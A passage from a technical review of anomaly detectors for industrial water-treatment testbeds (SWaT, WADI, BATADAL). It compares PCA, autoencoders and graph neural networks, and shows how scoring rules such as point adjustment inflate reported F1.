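The top three scores are too close to show which method is best, and the ten-hour attack raises the recall of any method that detects it. But the result does not depend on one particular window length. Kravchik and Shabtai tested windows of one to ten records, and every length from four upwards scored higher than the plain autoencoder. Even PCA on single records outscored Inoue and colleagues' LSTM, which had reached 0.803.

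An operator would still notice a difference between the methods. Windowed PCA found more of the attack records, but 8 per cent of the records it flagged were false alarms, compared with 3 per cent for the CNN.

On BATADAL, the autoencoder scored 0.919 and PCA scored 0.875. Part of this lead may come from reporting the autoencoder's best configuration, since the averages for single-layer versions ranged from 0.864 to 0.889. An earlier contest entry based on PCA, by Giacomoni and colleagues, scored higher than this PCA detector. It came third of seven, and the counts Taormina and colleagues report for it (341 attack hours found, 66 missed and 5 false alarms) give an F1 of 0.906. Taormina and colleagues nevertheless describe the relations between a water network's variables as generally nonlinear and recommend models such as neural networks.

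On BATADAL, windows lowered PCA's F1 from 0.875 with single records to 0.479 with ten. One likely reason is that BATADAL's records are further apart in time. Seven records cover about half a minute of the thinned-out SWaT data but most of a working day on BATADAL, during which demand and pump settings can change several times.

WADI was the hardest of the three for every method. The autoencoder scored 0.750, the CNN 0.714 and windowed PCA 0.683 at best. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether that last result came from windows of four or eight records, and about whether PCA with single records scored 0.54 or 0.653. The testbed's creators told Kravchik and Shabtai that some of its sensors were faulty or very noisy.

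Data preparation made a larger difference on WADI than the choice of method. Li and colleagues had reported an F1 of only 0.10 for PCA on the same testbed. Kravchik and Shabtai attribute their much higher score to removing unstable variables, which they identified by comparing the training and test files. A neural network may therefore outperform PCA in a published comparison because the data were poorly prepared for PCA.

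Later comparisons also favour simple methods. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), PCA and an autoencoder had almost equal AUCs on SWaT. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026), Yugay, Cui and colleagues used linear regression and matched or outperformed deep detectors on a range of benchmarks.

Kravchik and Shabtai had expected the autoencoders to outperform PCA and were "very surprised" by PCA's performance on SWaT. They recommend trying PCA first at a new plant. If PCA is not enough, they suggest combining an autoencoder with a CNN. If only one network can be used, they prefer the autoencoder, because a CNN usually needs tuning to get rid of false alarms.

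### Which relations a linear method can hold

Kravchik and Shabtai say the most likely explanation is that many relations between variables in SWaT are linear. Conti and colleagues repeat this explanation in their survey.

In a pipe where the flow is proportional to how far a valve is open, the flow might be 0 when the valve is shut, 1.25 cubic metres an hour when it is half open and 2.5 when it is fully open. These points lie on a line, so PCA can restore each of them from one number. A record with the valve shut and a flow of 2.5 lies off the line and produces a reconstruction error.

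Now suppose water flows only if a valve is open and a pump is running. With the flow scaled from 0 to 1, the four normal records (valve, pump, flow) are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first three lie on the plane where the flow is zero, and no other plane contains all three. The fourth lies above it, so no plane contains all four.

If the four records are equally common and PCA keeps two directions, it finds the plane closest to them overall. The error in the table is the distance between a record and its restored version.

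| Valve | Pump | Flow | Record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Off | 0 | Normal | 0.26 |
| Open | Off | 0 | Normal | 0.19 |
| Shut | On | 0 | Normal | 0.19 |
| Open | On | 1 | Normal | 0.12 |
| Open | On | 0.5 | False | 0.26 |
| Open | On | 0 | False | 0.65 |

PCA reconstructs none of the normal records exactly, but it can still detect a complete loss of flow, which produces an error of 0.65. It is less sensitive to partial losses. If the flow reading falls by less than half, the error is smaller than the one PCA makes when everything is switched off, so a threshold low enough to catch the fall would also raise an alarm whenever the pipe was idle.

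A neural network does not have this problem. If v is the valve and p is the pump, a single unit that computes max(0, v + p − 1) gives the correct flow for all four normal records. An autoencoder that passed v and p through its code and computed the flow this way would restore the normal records perfectly, and a halved flow would have an error of 0.5.

This relation may still look linear in a plant's records. If the PLC always opens the valve and starts the pump together, only the first and last of the four normal records ever occur, and two points always lie on a line. PCA could therefore have succeeded on SWaT even if the physics is nonlinear, because the control program may have kept the plant to a small set of states during the week of normal operation. In that case, either kind of detector could raise a false alarm when an operator first ran the pump with the valve shut.

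### Anomalies that are easy to restore

PCA and autoencoders depend on the assumption that abnormal records are harder to reconstruct than normal ones. Bouman and Heskes show that this is not always true, even if the training data contain no anomalies.

Their proof for PCA is short. Measure every record from the mean, and let a be any combination of the directions that PCA keeps, so that a = cVᵀ for some list of numbers c. Compressing and restoring a gives

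aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because the directions are at right angles and have length 1, which makes VᵀV the identity matrix. The error is exactly zero. Nothing in the proof limits the size of c, so a can be as far from the normal records as one likes. The same proof works for an autoencoder without nonlinear functions.

If the two flow meters normally read about 2.5 cubic metres an hour and both jump to 25, PCA still reconstructs the readings perfectly because they remain equal, even though the flow is ten times too high. Setting just one meter's reading to zero is a much smaller deviation, but it produces a clear error.

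Nonlinear functions do not reliably remove the problem. Units that compute max(0, s) stop switching on or off somewhere beyond the edge of the normal data, after which the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained such autoencoders on artificial datasets with two variables and found regions far outside the data where the error was close to zero. Functions that level off for large inputs, such as the sigmoid σ in an LSTM's gates, did better. But when the normal data formed two separate groups, networks with these functions had low errors in a region between them.

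Bouman and Heskes found similar failures with images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and then constructed an image that resembled none of them. The constructed image's error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether this happened depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and the regions of low error could disappear after one pass through the training data and return after the next. When a network is trained only on normal data, there is no sure way to know whether it will fail on future anomalies. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for low-error points far from the training data before relying on a network.

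They did not test plant records, but the same failures could plausibly occur there. A surge that raises all flows in proportion may pass as normal, which is another reason to keep a plant's ordinary alarms. Low error between groups of normal records is a risk for equipment that is normally either fully open or fully shut. If a valve sticks halfway and the flow is half its usual value, the record lies midway between the two normal states, and a detector may reconstruct it accurately even though the valve has failed.

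An attacker might also look for such points on purpose. Kravchik and Shabtai tested this with 18 SWaT attacks that falsified sensor readings, assuming an attacker who knows every weight in the network. They used a gradient search, which adjusts the false readings in small steps to reduce the detector's error. In attack 7, the attackers reported a high level in the stage 3 tank so that the PLC would let the tank run low. Against a CNN that monitored only this level, the search found readings that kept the false high level and raised no alarm. When the CNN also monitored one other variable, the search could avoid an alarm only by giving up the false high level, so the attack would no longer have worked. Autoencoders gave similar results.

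This suggests that an attacker who controls a few sensors will have trouble reaching a distant point with a low error, because the other readings would have to change to match. An attacker who can also feed false readings to the detector may succeed, as Erba and colleagues did against an autoencoder. Kravchik and Shabtai had no access to the testbed, so they could only infer from the recorded data whether an altered attack would still have drained the tank.

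## Graph networks that learn which variables depend on which

Autoencoders and convolutional networks mix variables without recording which depends on which. Such a network may have learned that a valve controls a flow, but an engineer would have trouble finding this in its weights. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, argue that most earlier detectors do not explicitly learn which sensors are related, and that this makes it harder to detect a broken relationship and explain it to an operator.

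These detectors use a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each variable is a node, and a link from a valve to a flow meter means that the network uses the valve's readings to forecast the flow. A graph neural network computes a result for each node from that node's data and the data of the nodes linked to it.

Ordinary graph networks are poorly suited to industrial plants. They need the graph as an input, but nobody has a list of which of SWaT's 51 variables depend on which. They also apply the same weights to every node, although a pressure sensor and a pump behave very differently.

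### The Graph Deviation Network

Deng and Hooi's Graph Deviation Network (GDN) deals with both problems by giving each variable i an embedding vᵢ, a list of numbers that describes how the variable behaves. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights. To choose the links, GDN computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of variables:

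e(i, j) = vᵢ · vⱼ / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|).

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each variable gets links from the k variables most similar to it. An engineer who knows that some variables cannot affect each other can rule out links between them in advance.

GDN then decides how much weight to give each neighbour. If xᵢ is the list of recent readings of variable i, the steps are

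gᵢ = [vᵢ, W xᵢ]

π(i, j) = LeakyReLU(a · [gᵢ, gⱼ])

αᵢⱼ = exp(π(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(π(i, k))

zᵢ = max(0, αᵢᵢ W xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W xⱼ).

Square brackets join lists end to end. The matrix W and the list a contain learned weights that all variables share. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The sum over k covers variable i and its neighbours, and the sum over j covers only the neighbours. The α values, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the current readings, so a neighbour can count for more at one moment than at another.

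Finally, GDN multiplies each zᵢ by vᵢ, entry by entry, and fully connected layers turn the products into forecasts. In the published formula, these layers receive the products for all variables together. A network built that way can use one variable to forecast another even if the graph has no link from the first to the second, so the graph does not show every dependency.

The detector scales the forecast error eᵢ of each variable:

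aᵢ = (eᵢ − median) / IQR.

IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles of that variable's errors. A few huge errors hardly change the median or the IQR, but they would inflate the mean and standard deviation that Kravchik and Shabtai used. The score is the largest aᵢ, smoothed with a moving average. GDN raises an alarm when the score exceeds its highest value on held-back normal data, so a plant can set the threshold without recorded attacks.

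### One forecast with three variables

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Its three variables are a valve, the flow meter behind it and a conductivity sensor, with readings scaled from 0 to 1. Each variable has an embedding of two numbers and one link (k = 1).

| Variable | Embedding | Last two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Flow meter | (0.8, 0.6) | 0, 0.2 |
| Valve | (1, 0) | 0, 1 |
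| Conductivity | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 |

The flow meter has a similarity of 0.8 to the valve and 0.6 to the conductivity sensor, so it gets its link from the valve. The conductivity sensor has a similarity of 0 to the valve, so it gets its link from the flow meter. The flow therefore helps forecast the conductivity, but not the other way round.

The valve has just opened, and the flow has begun to rise. To keep the arithmetic short, let W leave the readings unchanged. Suppose π is 0 for the flow meter with itself and 1.10 for the flow meter with the valve. The exponentials are 1 and 3, which gives attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Then

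z = 0.25 × (0, 0.2) + 0.75 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.8).

Multiplying by the flow meter's embedding gives (0, 0.48). If the final layer multiplies the second number by 1.5 and uses nothing else, the forecast is 0.72. A network that copied the last reading would have forecast 0.2.

Suppose the model predicts a flow meter reading of 0.72, and the meter's errors have a median of 0.02 and an IQR of 0.02. If the actual reading is 0.74, the error is 0.02 and the scaled error is 0. If an attacker holds the reading at 0.2, the error is 0.52 and the scaled error is (0.52 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 25. The score before smoothing is the largest scaled error across the sensors. If the valve's scaled error is 0.8 and the conductivity sensor's is 1.5, the score is 1.5 in the normal case and 25 in the attack.

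### GDN's results on SWaT and WADI

Deng and Hooi reduced the data to one record for every ten seconds and dropped the first six hours. GDN forecasts each record from the previous five, or 50 seconds of data. Each embedding has 64 numbers on SWaT and 128 on WADI, and each variable has 15 neighbours on SWaT and 30 on WADI. The scores are record-level.

| Method | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI precision | WADI recall | WADI F1 |
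|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| LSTM variational autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder with Gaussian mixture (DAGMM) | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

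Two other methods, one based on nearest neighbours and one that combined several simple detectors, had an F1 of 0.10 or less on both datasets.

GDN's lead is partly due to weak baselines. Deng and Hooi took some of the baseline scores from the MAD-GAN paper. They report an F1 of 0.23 for PCA on SWaT, but Kravchik and Shabtai reached 0.879 with PCA on the same dataset, which is higher than GDN's score. Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder also outscored GDN on WADI, though only after they removed the unstable variables.

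GDN's recall of 0.68 on SWaT is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that found only the ten-hour attack would have a recall of about 0.66. GDN may have detected very little of the other 35 attacks.

Deng and Hooi tested the parts of the network by changing one at a time:

| Version | SWaT F1 | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full GDN | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Every variable linked to every other | 0.78 | 0.51 |
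| Attention without embeddings | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Equal weights for all neighbours | 0.68 | 0.48 |

On SWaT, removing attention hurt GDN most, lowering precision from 0.99 to 0.71. The learned choice of links added only 0.03 to F1, which could be chance, since GDN's F1 on SWaT had a standard deviation of 0.045 between runs in a later comparison by other researchers.

### FuSAGNet and TranAD

Han and Woo (2022), in *Learning Sparse Latent Graph Representations for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, combined a graph network with an autoencoder in a detector called FuSAGNet (Fused Sparse Autoencoder and Graph Net). Part of its source code comes from GDN. The autoencoder compresses the readings into a sparse code, in which most numbers are close to zero. One part of the network reconstructs the readings from this code, and a graph network uses the same code to forecast the next readings.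 The anomaly score uses both errors. FuSAGNet also uses each sensor's stage when it learns the graph. When Lee, Yoon and colleagues ran the official implementation in 2026, it averaged an F1 of 0.775 on SWaT and 0.530 on WADI.

*TranAD* (Tuli, Casale and Jennings, 2022) uses a transformer and has no graph. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, process a whole sequence at once and use attention to weigh its parts. TranAD reconstructs a window of ten records twice. The errors from the first attempt become an extra input to the second, so the network can give more weight to the parts it reconstructed badly. One of its two decoders is trained to reduce the second error and the other to increase it, which is meant to make small deviations easier to see. The score is the average of the two errors. TranAD sets a threshold for each variable by fitting a statistical distribution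 to the highest scores.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.976 | 0.700 | 0.815 |
| WADI | 0.353 | 0.830 | 0.495 |

GDN scored 0.810 on SWaT in the same comparison. Five of the ten rival detectors, including GDN, had the same recall, 0.6957, which suggests that they all found the same attacks. Tuli and colleagues also replaced the transformer with a plain feed-forward network, which barely changed the F1 on SWaT, from 0.815 to 0.814, but reduced it to 0.218 on WADI. SWaT scores of this kind are therefore a poor way to tell a good design from a mediocre one.

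### Adding knowledge of the stages

GDN has to find every link in the data, though a plant's engineers already know which devices belong to which stage and how water flows between stages. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, took this information from the process diagrams of SWaT and WADI and used it to build three graphs:

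- a free graph, which can link any two variables, as in GDN
- a same-stage graph, which links only variables in the same stage
- an adjacent-stage graph, which links only variables in stages that are directly connected.

Each variable has two embeddings, one for when it influences others and one for when others influence it. GDN's similarity is the same in both directions, but two embeddings allow the model to represent a pump that strongly influences the level without the reverse being true. A convolutional network first summarises the last 15 records of each variable. A separate attention network then processes each graph, and a final layer combines their outputs into a forecast. The scoring follows GDN's, with the median and IQR taken from the training data.

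Averaged over ten runs, the record-level F1 was 0.823 on SWaT and 0.649 on WADI, the highest in a comparison with eleven other detectors. Precision and recall were 0.966 and 0.719 on SWaT and 0.758 and 0.568 on WADI. Removing graphs lowered the F1:

| Graphs used | SWaT F1 | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.823 | 0.649 |
| Same-stage and adjacent-stage | 0.807 | 0.598 |
| Free and same-stage | 0.800 | 0.611 |
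| Free and adjacent-stage | 0.792 | 0.612 |
| Free only | 0.777 | 0.592 |

The standard deviations on SWaT were between 0.023 and 0.036, so the smaller differences there are uncertain. The gap between the first and last rows is more convincing. The free graph also helped, especially on WADI, perhaps because some dependencies cross the boundaries in the diagrams.

These scores are optimistic because Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1, which requires attack labels. They also report selecting the network's settings by F1 on a validation set taken from the normal data. F1 is not meaningful on a set without attacks, so labelled data may have influenced this choice too.

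Two SWaT attacks show how the extra graphs can help. In one, the attackers kept the valve MV303 from opening. MV303 normally moves with MV301, another valve in stage 3, when the plant flushes the ultrafiltration membrane. The versions with the same-stage graph produced large errors on MV301 during the attack, but the version with only the free graph did not.

In the other, the attackers raised the reading of the water-quality sensor AIT504 in stage 5. The versions with the adjacent-stage graph kept forecasting a normal value because the flow meter FIT401 in stage 4 had not changed. The version with only the free graph followed the false readings, as earlier forecasters had done when data was falsified slowly.

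### A graph that changes with the readings

GDN's links stay fixed after training, and only its attention weights change. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, let the links change too. Their network, STA-GNN, summarises each variable's last six records, or one minute of data, and compares the summaries. It adds a fixed similarity between the variables, either learned or supplied by an engineer, and uses the result together with attention to choose each variable's six strongest neighbours at that moment.

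STA-GNN outputs a probability for each on/off state of the pumps and valves and uses squared error only for continuous sensor readings. Its anomaly score is the average error over all variables, whereas GDN uses the maximum, so a disturbance confined to one device affects STA-GNN's score less.

On the 2015 SWaT recording, the version tuned for the highest F1 reached 0.77 and found 15 attacks. An ordinary autoencoder had almost the same F1, 0.72, but found only five. Koistinen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-hour attack.

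They also tried a threshold that does not need attack labels. It applies to the increase in the score from one record to the next. They set it so that about one normal record in a thousand would trigger an alarm, which at ten seconds a record is roughly one false alarm every three hours. This version found 20 attacks, but its F1 was only 0.03. A long attack may trigger only one alarm, when it begins, so nearly all of its records count as missed.

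With this threshold, STA-GNN raised an alarm at the start of attack 30, in which the attackers froze the level reading while the tank drained. The variables with the largest errors included LIT101, the falsified level sensor, but also several devices in stages 2 and 5. After about five minutes, the network also detected attack 19 on AIT504, which the sequence-to-sequence networks had missed.

Koistinen and colleagues then applied the trained network to SWaT recordings from 2017 and 2019. On the 2017 recording, which contains no attacks, false alarms rose to three or four an hour.

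### Do the links match the plant?

A link can reflect a pipe, a control rule, or two devices that happen to move together. Any of these is useful for detection as long as the pattern lasts. If two unconnected pumps have always run on the same schedule and an operator changes one pump's schedule, a network that forecasts each pump from the other will raise a false alarm. A physical connection, such as a valve's effect on the flow downstream, still holds after a schedule changes.

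GDN is trained to reduce forecast error, so training rewards any correlation that improves the forecast, whether or not it reflects a physical link. Each variable's neighbours are the k variables with the most similar embeddings. A small change to an embedding usually leaves the same k variables selected, so the error gives no direct signal about whether a different link would have been better. The embeddings improve only because the attention and the final layers also use them.

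The number of links is another reason for doubt. GDN gives each of SWaT's 51 variables 15 neighbours, for a total of 765 links, or 30 per cent of all possible links. Even a backup pump that never ran during the week of training data gets 15 neighbours, though the data can hardly show what that pump depends on.

Deng and Hooi's evidence is mixed on whether the learned links are physical. In one WADI attack, false readings from a flow meter produced the highest score at the valve that controls that flow, and the graph had a strong link from the meter to the valve. That link is clearly physical. But when they plotted the embeddings, the group they singled out consisted of sensors that measure similar quantities in different tanks with similar functions. Such sensors can behave alike without affecting each other.

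GDN can also miss real connections. During membrane flushing, signals from the pump and flow meter in stage 6 change together with those from a valve and a pressure sensor in stage 3. Lee and colleagues found that GDN missed some of the links among these four devices, while their own network detected them all.

STA-GNN had the opposite problem. Without an engineer's graph, it often linked pumps or valves that behaved alike but were far apart and had no causal connection. In the example Koistinen and colleagues show, supplying a graph based on the plant's stages removed these links, but the researchers warn that it may also suppress real long-range ones. They compared the set of links behind each of 20 alarms with documented dependencies and judged 12 sets correct or partly correct. A set could count as partly correct even if it had a link in the wrong direction, and the researchers describe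 themselves as non-experts in water treatment.

Detecting attacks well is weak evidence that a model has learned the right links between variables. In *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues (2026) ran GDN on SWaT with several graphs. They measured the volume under the surface (VUS), which extends AUC by also varying how closely an alarm must match the labelled start and end of an attack. VUS-ROC corresponds to ordinary AUC, and VUS-PR uses precision and recall.

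| Graph | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the plant's layout | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Learned by GDN | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Inferred from statistics | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Every variable linked to every other | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A random graph did almost as well as the learned one. Attention may explain this, because it can give useless neighbours a low weight. Bello and colleagues conclude that attention makes graph networks robust when the graph is uncertain. The layout graph is only a rough guide to the plant's connections, since it links all variables that share a stage or measure similar properties.

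According to *Domain-Prior-Regularized Graph Modeling for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a learned graph can also differ from one training run to the next and may reflect coincidences in the data. The paper's proposed method starts from a directed graph of known physical couplings.

Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, using the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and other units. They used the plant's layout and control system to list 22 pairs of variables with a known physical relation. They trained a graph attention network on fault-free data, let it link any variable to any other, and checked whether the known pairs received high attention weights.

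The network detected faults well, but its attention missed some of the necessary pairs in every setting Ammar Khodja and colleagues tried. They therefore suspect a basic limit of learning links through reconstruction rather than poor tuning. They add that most earlier studies never checked their links against a list of necessary pairs. The result may not fully apply to GDN, which forecasts the next record, because knowing which variables change before others helps more with forecasting than with reconstruction. None of these studies checked GDN's links against a list of SWaT's physical connections.

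## How the scoring rule changes the results

Most of the detectors described so far have similar record-level F1 scores on SWaT, between 0.77 and 0.88, but the number of attacks they find varies far more. In Koistinen and colleagues' test, for example, a detector with an F1 score of 0.77 found 15 attacks, while one with a score of 0.72 found five. A detector can also rank near the top under one scoring rule and near the bottom under another.

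### One attack decides the score

A detector that flags every record as an attack has an F1 of only about 0.22 on SWaT, because 12.14 per cent of the records in the attack file (54,621 of 449,919) belong to attacks.

A detector that found only the longest attack and raised no false alarms would miss 35 of the 36 attacks but still have an F1 of 0.79. By Kravchik and Shabtai's count, this attack lasted 35,899 seconds, so recall would be 35,899 / 54,621 = 0.66. The F1 is higher than MAD-GAN's (0.77) and close to that of Inoue and colleagues' LSTM (0.803), one of the best results of 2017. A detector that found the other 35 attacks, also without false alarms, would have a recall of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.51.

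The length of the attack is slightly uncertain. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detection, puts the attack's share of all attack records at 63 per cent, not 66. The difference is about 1,500 records, the length of one of the longer ordinary attacks, so the larger figure may count two back-to-back attacks as one. With the smaller share, a detector that found only this attack would have an F1 of 0.77.

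Inoue and colleagues' network had a recall of 0.678, so it flagged about 37,030 attack records. If it flagged all 35,899 seconds of the long attack, it found only about 1,130 of the remaining 18,722 attack records, or 6 per cent.

### Point adjustment

Many researchers apply point adjustment to a detector's alarms before computing F1. If the detector flags at least one record of an attack, point adjustment treats every record of that attack as flagged. It leaves alarms outside the attacks unchanged.

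Suppose a log of 1,000 seconds contains one attack that lasts 120 seconds. A detector flags ten seconds, and only one of them falls within the attack.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged records | 1 | 120 |
| Falsely flagged records | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.008 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.015 | 0.96 |

Nine of the ten alarms were false, but the adjusted score is nearly perfect.

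A detector that raises alarms at random can exploit this if the attacks are long. If it flags each second with probability p, it misses an attack of L seconds with probability (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.01, it has a 37 per cent chance of missing SWaT's shortest attack, which lasted 100 seconds. For a 500-second attack the chance is 0.7 per cent, and for attack 30, which lasted 20 minutes, it is about six in a million. After adjustment, nearly all attack records count as found, while only 1 per cent of the normal records count as false alarms. Precision is then about

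0.1214 / (0.1214 + 0.01 × 0.8786) = 0.93,

and F1 is about 0.96.

### Random scores and untrained networks

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this on five datasets. They gave each record a random score between 0 and 1, averaged the results of five runs and compared them with those of seven published detectors. The table shows some of the SWaT results. USAD trains two autoencoders that share an encoder, OmniAnomaly is a variational autoencoder for time series, and THOC is a recurrent network that works at several time scales.

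| Method | Point-adjusted F1 | Record-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| THOC | 0.880 | 0.612 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 |

With point adjustment, the random scores beat all seven detectors on both SWaT and WADI. On WADI, they reached 0.965, while the best detector, GDN, reached 0.855.

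The last two rows show a different problem, which remains even without point adjustment. An untrained network has small random weights, so its output is close to zero whatever the input. Its reconstruction error is therefore roughly the size of the readings, and an attack that pushes a reading to an extreme value raises the anomaly score. On SWaT, only GDN and USAD had a higher record-level F1 than the untrained network, and USAD's lead was 0.002. Kim and colleagues propose requiring every new detector to beat this baseline. An F1 of 0.789 is also almost exactly what a detector would get if it found only the long attack.

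PA%K, a proposed remedy for point adjustment, counts every record in an attack as detected only if the detector flags more than K per cent of them. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment and K = 100 gives the record-level score. With K = 20, a detector has to flag more than 240 of the 1,200 seconds in attack 30. A random detector could do this by flagging a quarter of all records, but it would also flag a quarter of the normal records, and its F1 on SWaT would be about 0.52.

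Since any choice of K is somewhat arbitrary, Kim and colleagues suggest computing F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and taking the area under the curve. On SWaT, this area was 0.88 for a trained encoder-decoder network and 0.41 for random scores. They intended PA%K to supplement other measures.

Another remedy is to subtract what a random detector would score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows this correction from research on clustering:

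adjusted score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score).

With this formula, GDN's record-level F1 in the table becomes (0.81 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216) = 0.76. Its point-adjusted F1 becomes −1.1, which is negative because random scores did better than GDN.

### Counting each attack once

Point adjustment has a sensible motive. An operator who gets an alarm in the first minute of attack 30 can check the tank, so it hardly matters whether the alarm continues for the next 19 minutes. Record labels are also imperfect, since they mark the plant's recovery after an attack as normal. Kim and colleagues also point out that some SWaT records labeled "attack" look much like normal operation, so record-level F1 can underrate a detector that doesn't flag them.

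Neither argument requires point adjustment, though. It mainly distorts precision, because one lucky alarm turns into hundreds of correct ones, which then outweigh the false alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score of Garg and colleagues for cases where one warning per attack is enough. This score is the harmonic mean of record-level precision and attack-level recall. Each attack counts once in the recall, but a false alarm lowers the precision as much as it would under record-level scoring.

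The next table applies three rules to imaginary detectors on SWaT.

| Detector | Attacks found | Record-level F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Composite F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every record | 36 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Flags 1% of records at random | Nearly all | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Finds only the longest attack | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Finds all but the longest attack | 35 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
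| Flags one second of each attack | 36 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The last three detectors raise no false alarms. For an operator who needs only one warning, the composite score gives the most sensible ranking. However, it gives the detector in the last row full credit even if its single alarm comes in the last second of an attack, when the tank may already have overflowed.

*TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives a detector credit for an attack only if it raises an alarm within the attack's first k records. It can also count each attack as a single event when computing precision, so that the many records in a long attack do not outweigh the false alarms. The right value of k depends on the plant. A pump that runs dry may need a response within minutes, while a slow change in water chemistry may allow more time.

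### Range-based scores

Range-based measures also give each attack equal weight, but they take into account how much of it the detector flagged. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a version in which an attack's contribution to recall is

γ × (flagged records / L), where γ = ((L − 1) / L)^(n − 1).

Here L is the attack's length in records and n is the number of separate alarms that overlap it. Recall is the average over all attacks. Precision is the same calculation with attacks and alarms swapped, so it is an average over alarms, and each alarm counts according to how much of it lies within an attack.

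With one record every ten seconds, attack 30 has 120 records. A single alarm that covers 30 of them contributes 0.25. If the detector flags the same 30 records in ten separate bursts, γ is (119 / 120)⁹ = 0.93 and the contribution falls to 0.23. The small penalty reflects the nuisance of repeated alarms about one event.

*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes time-aware scores, which combine the two ideas. Recall is a weighted average of two parts. The first part, with weight α, is 1 if the detector flagged at least a share θ of the attack and 0 otherwise. The second part is the share it flagged. If α is 0.8, θ is 0.2 and a detector flags a quarter of an attack, the attack counts as detected and contributes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. If θ is 0.3 instead, the attack contributes only 0.05. Such scores can fit a plant's needs more closely than F1,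 but researchers who choose different settings cannot compare their results.

### Five detectors on the same data

Lamberts and colleagues ran five detectors on SWaT and scored them in several ways. The detectors were TABOR, PASAD, the sequence-to-sequence networks, one that learns invariants from the data, and SIMPLE, which does little more than check whether readings stay within limits. For comparison, they added a detector that raised an alarm on each record with 50 per cent probability.

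All five had an accuracy above 0.75, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.88.

The sequence-to-sequence networks had by far the lowest record-level recall. They missed the longest attack but found most of the others, much like the hypothetical detector with an F1 of 0.51. Their alarm responds to a change in the error, so it probably stopped once the plant had settled into its disturbed state. Under an enhanced version of the time-aware scores, the same networks had some of the highest recall, and SIMPLE had the highest precision and F1.

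The invariant detector outscored the others on many measures. But when Lamberts and colleagues plotted the alarms over time, they judged it the least usable of the five because it raised so many brief false alarms. A false alarm lasting a few seconds barely lowers record-level precision, but an operator still has to respond to it. The detector did badly only on the enhanced time-aware scores.

Newer measures can also mislead. The affiliation score was meant to resist random alarms, but the random detector had a higher affiliation F1 than both PASAD and TABOR. Lamberts and colleagues conclude that no single measure can capture every operator's goals, and recommend reporting several measures with a plot of the alarms. They note that an earlier re-test of reconstruction detectors also found that record-level scores could be misleading, and favoured measures designed for time series.

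In a survey of 609 papers published up to 2021, record-level measures made up about 90 per cent of the metrics. Only 16 papers used one of the newer measures for time series, and 157 gave no numerical measure. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no figure that reflects false alarms, so a detector whose alarm was always on could have achieved perfect recall without the paper showing the problem. Papers that tested on the SWaT dataset compared their detector with 2.4 others on average, although shared datasets and metrics would have allowed about ten comparisons.

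### Simple baselines against deep networks

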